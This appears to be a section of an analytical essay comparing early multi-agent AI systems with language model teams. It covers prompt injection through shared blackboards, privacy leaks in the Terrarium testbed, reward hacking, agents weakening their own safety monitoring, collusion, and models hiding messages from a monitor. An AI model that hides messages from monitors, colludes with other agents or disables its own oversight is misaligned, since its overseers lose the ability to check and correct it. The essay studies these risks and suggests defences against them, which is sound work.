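1. Both kinds of system divide work among specialists that make mistakes.
2. The early systems' difficulties came from dividing the work, not from the technology of the time.
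3. So the early findings about those difficulties carry over to language models.

### Testing the argument

Many current systems divide work among fallible specialists, as Meta's 14 agents for different subjects clearly do. But models that all answer the same question and then vote are not dividing the work. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, point out that several so-called multi-agent systems do little more than this. The early findings about combining answers apply to such systems, but the findings about seams between specialists mostly do not.

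Language models also make mistakes less predictably. A specialist in Hearsay-II would normally repeat its mistake given the same input, so a programmer could reproduce and study it. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that books flights to a conference. One time it chooses a return flight after the last session, and the next time one on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. A supervisor can therefore infer less about the next run from one good run than Hearsay-II's programmers could.

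Researchers can test whether dividing the work causes the difficulties by keeping the technology the same and changing only the division. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, holding the instructions, tools and computing budget constant and varying only the coordination. In their 2025 tests, every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning.

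*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which two models based on GPT-3.5 had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Failure was very likely because the models had opposite rules and no chance to agree on one, so the figure doesn't show how often real teams fail. But both conditions used the same underlying technology, so the extra failures must have come from the specialised training.

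Only some of the early difficulties came from dividing work among experts, while others came from the technology of the time. ABE's developers had to write code to translate between programs, and the builders of slow systems could run only a few tests.

Even if it were true of all of them, the conclusion would also depend on assuming that language models have no new remedy for the old difficulties and no new faults that matter more.

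### Are builders repeating known problems?

The field of multi-agent systems grew out of the distributed AI of the 1980s and studies how independent programs cooperate, compete and communicate. La Malfa and colleagues, including Michael Wooldridge, one of the field's best-known researchers, argue that builders of language model teams have borrowed the field's vocabulary but ignored its results. They think the builders may lose time on problems the field has already solved.

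La Malfa and colleagues use timing as one example. Programmers have standard ways to handle new data that reaches an agent before it has finished with the last batch, such as storing the data or telling the sender to wait. Yet they found only 22 papers that modelled or discussed language model agents working at their own pace, while one public list of papers on such teams had more than 1,400 entries. Most systems run their agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel. That can be slow, but it can be a reasonable choice. Hearsay-II's builders also chose a fixed order for the lower levels in their September 1976 redesign, partly because it made the specialists simpler.

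The critics have a stronger case about communication. In the 1990s, researchers designed message languages such as KQML, which label each message by its purpose, for example as a statement or a request. Most language model agents write to one another in ordinary language. Dignum and Dignum imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has a software assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant should only look up the time, but it might ask the visitor and mention who wanted to know. An older agent language has separate message types for these two requests. A sender using ordinary language can also make the distinction but may not think to, whereas the formal language forces the sender to choose.

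*Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) also complains about new names for old ideas, and lists existing work on negotiation, trust and reputation that builders could use. Researchers naturally value their own field's results, but Dignum and Dignum accept that their community is partly to blame for the neglect because it failed to communicate its work.

The neglect of papers is also weak evidence of practical failures. La Malfa and colleagues rely partly on the study by Cemri and colleagues for evidence of such failures, but that study's category of misalignment between agents includes faults that a single agent can have. La Malfa and colleagues' position paper is more convincing as a list of known solutions to try than as a measurement of how much harm the neglect has done.

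### What plain language can repair

A language model can ask about a message that makes no sense, even if no programmer foresaw the problem. If the factory's supplier answers "5", for example, the model can ask for the unit, whereas a wrapper in ABE could have asked only if its developer had anticipated the question.

A language model can read the description of an unfamiliar tool and work out how to use it, but its behaviour is harder to predict and verify than that of older programs (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology*).

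*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that current models can correct one another. The paper's system, DeLM, has no orchestrator. Agents running on the same model take tasks from a shared list and post their findings in a shared log. An agent that finds a fault in another's result posts a warning that explains when the fault occurs. Each agent must address the relevant warnings before it submits its complete solution.

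On ten long command-line tasks, two DeLM agents running on GPT-6-Astra scored 85.0 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the same model. With Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM scored 93.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 81.7 percent. DeLM also finished 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The researchers chose tasks that took Codex at least 15 minutes because long tasks give agents more to coordinate. DeLM's advantage would probably be smaller on short tasks.

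The agents explained faults in words, but within a fairly strict structure. Each entry has a declared type, such as a finding or a failed approach, and agents can't edit old entries. Only one agent can claim each task. When Mao and colleagues removed any one of the coordination mechanisms, two agents were only about as fast as one. DeLM is therefore good evidence for repair in plain language, but also for the structured workspace that Hearsay-II's builders favoured.

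Plain language can introduce errors as well. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the articles. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Some of the styles were humorous, and the model is old, so a team of current models would probably lose less information. DeLM reduces the problem by letting agents attach original files to their summaries.

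Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents that share a goal to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. *Single-agent Scaling Fails Multi-agent Intelligence* (2025), which covers 41 models and seven benchmarks, disputes the assumption that these abilities appear on their own. DeLM's results suggest that good models can already cooperate well in programming, where running a test often shows which agent is right.

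Repair also depends on someone noticing the misunderstanding. "5" is obviously incomplete, but "5 days" looks fine even if the supplier meant five working days. Language models therefore weaken the early lesson that every format needs its own translation code much more than they weaken the lesson about unstated assumptions.

### Roles set by instructions

The syllable specialist in Hearsay-II could only propose syllables, because its program did nothing else. A language model's role often exists only as text in its instructions. In Han and Zhang's blackboard system, an expert consists of a title, a short description of its expertise and a randomly chosen model. Giving a model the title "chemist" does not add to its knowledge of chemistry, although the title may affect how the model uses the knowledge it has.

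Models can also drift out of their roles. La Malfa and colleagues describe a system called Camel, in which two models work on a task by prompting each other. The models sometimes swapped roles, repeated instructions or got stuck in endless exchanges. In another system, agents departed from their assigned identities and claimed abilities they did not have. Both systems date from 2023, and current models probably keep to their roles better.

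A supervisor can learn from a role description what the designer wanted an agent to do, but not what the agent can do. If a reviewing agent must not change files, withholding permission is safer than telling it not to. Dignum and Dignum suggest a stricter arrangement, where a conventional program keeps the goal and checks the result while a language model handles the practical details. For the conference trip, the program could reject any return flight that leaves before the last session ends, though someone would still have to think of that rule.

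One of the most useful early methods was to remove a specialist and see how the results changed. This works less well with language models because their roles are flexible. If a supervisor removes the critic from a team, another agent may start to criticise, so an unchanged result would not prove that the critic had contributed nothing.

Flexible roles also help a team cope with losing a member. In DeLM, if an agent stops before finishing a task, any agent that needs the result can produce it. But flexible roles strengthen the case for limiting what each specialist can read and change, because the way a specialist is built no longer confines it to one role.

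### Data that can carry instructions

A wrong hypothesis on Hearsay-II's blackboard could waste a specialist's processing time, but it could not change the specialist's instructions. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, and it may follow an instruction that appears in the data. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. A shared workspace increases the danger. In Han and Zhang's system, each selected agent receives the whole blackboard as a prompt, so one harmful message can reach every agent that acts after it.

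*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a testbed for studying attacks on groups of agents. The testbed uses blackboards because a central place for messages makes the agents' exchanges easier to inspect. In the main test, ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini scheduled meetings. Each shared blackboards with some of the others and had private preferences. The researchers could estimate the best and worst possible schedules, so they could measure an attack's damage on a scale from 0 to 100.

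Attacks on privacy and on the system's availability always succeeded. An agent instructed to protect other agents' private information still revealed it when another agent asked. Overloading the agents with text stopped the system in all 30 runs.

Attempts to spoil the schedule had little effect. The score was 81.8 without an attack, 81.7 with one hostile agent, and 79.1 after an outsider had corrupted messages three times. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was typically 5 to 10 points. Nakamura and colleagues write that a single hostile agent is enough to misalign the entire system, but this claim is much stronger than their figures support. The leaks are more worrying, because a supervisor who checked only the quality of the schedule would not have noticed them.

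Harmful instructions can also spread from agent to agent through routine exchanges. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which this happened, in one case across a simulated network of up to a million agents.

This difference is a reason not to copy Hearsay-II's rule that any specialist could read and change the blackboard. It also weakens the finding that loosely connected specialists can correct one another, because a corrupted entry may affect the agents that should correct it. Permissions like PatchBoard's matter more, though an entry in a permitted field can still contain a harmful instruction.

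Records of which agents wrote and read each entry also become more useful. A supervisor who finds a corrupted message can use these records to identify the agents that may have acted on it. If the monitor is a language model, it also needs protection, because it reads the same text.

### One model behind several specialists

Hearsay-II's specialists were separate programs that used different kinds of knowledge, so a fault in the pronunciation dictionary did not put the same fault into the grammar. A team today may consist entirely of copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to depend on a few similar models, because the most advanced models are so expensive to train. Using models from several companies helps only a little, since they often make the same mistakes.

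However, using the same model can make cooperation easier. In the driving experiment, the models without special training rarely got in each other's way, probably because they tended to behave alike. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents built on the same model may also find it easier to reason about one another. A team of copies may therefore misunderstand one another less often but share more errors, so its supervisor should not treat smooth cooperation as a sign that the answer is right.

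Sharing results can spread errors in a similar way. When Mao and colleagues increased the number of DeLM agents from two to four, accuracy on the command-line tasks fell by three to four points, though it was still higher than every rival system's. Each agent built less of its own solution and took more from the others, so a defect in one component could spread to several solutions.

A team of copies of one model is also less likely to benefit from the error correction that Erman and Lesser saw between specialists with different views of a problem. The lesson from Mycin about counting the same evidence twice applies more strongly to such a team. The findings about control mostly still apply, because an orchestrator still has to choose between unreliable leads.

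Hearsay-II's programmers could replace one specialist and see what changed. When several agents share a language model, updating that model changes all of them at once. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. A supervisor could move one agent to the new version first and compare its work with the others'.

### Aims that nobody intended

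No specialist in Hearsay-II had anything to gain from a misleading rating. Wrong ratings came from poor rules or poor data. Developers train language models partly by rewarding results, and a model may learn to get the reward in unintended ways, like the Google model that took shortcuts without mentioning them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

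Several models may also work together against their supervisor's wishes. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, whether or not the systems intend it. They cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted automatic pricing programs from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs, though much simpler than language models, had learned to keep prices high without being told to cooperate.

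Another study they describe tested whether language models could pass hidden messages past an equally capable monitor. GPT-4 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 18 percent. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the result is evidence that they can, but not that they tend to do it unprompted. The success rate rose when the models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked, which agents that have worked together on a long task could easily have.

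Collusion between models would undermine any arrangement where one checks another. Some researchers think designers can easily prevent it by restricting how agents communicate and by giving them different training and objectives. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies that test whether existing safety methods would withstand it. In the meantime, a supervisor can avoid rewarding the checking model for the team's success, and can insert known errors into the work to see whether the checker reports them.

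The early findings help less with this difference than with the others. Hearsay-II's specialists all served one goal. Even in Pilot's Associate, the programs gave conflicting advice because of objectives their designers had chosen. Hammond and colleagues think that more capable models may make conflict and collusion worse, while failures between agents with the same goal should decline. If they are right, the early projects mostly studied a kind of failure that is likely to matter less.

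Later research on multi-agent systems studied agents that serve their own interests. One branch, mechanism design, looks for rules under which such agents still behave in a desirable way. Another, trust and reputation modeling, tracks each agent's reliability over time. Dignum and Dignum report that builders today rarely use mechanism design and do not model trust or reputation.

Both could help, but neither solves the problem of unintended aims. To make honesty benefit each agent, a designer has to know the agent's goals, and a supervisor may not know a trained model's goals. A good reputation on routine tasks is also limited evidence of what an agent will do when it has a chance to disable its monitor.
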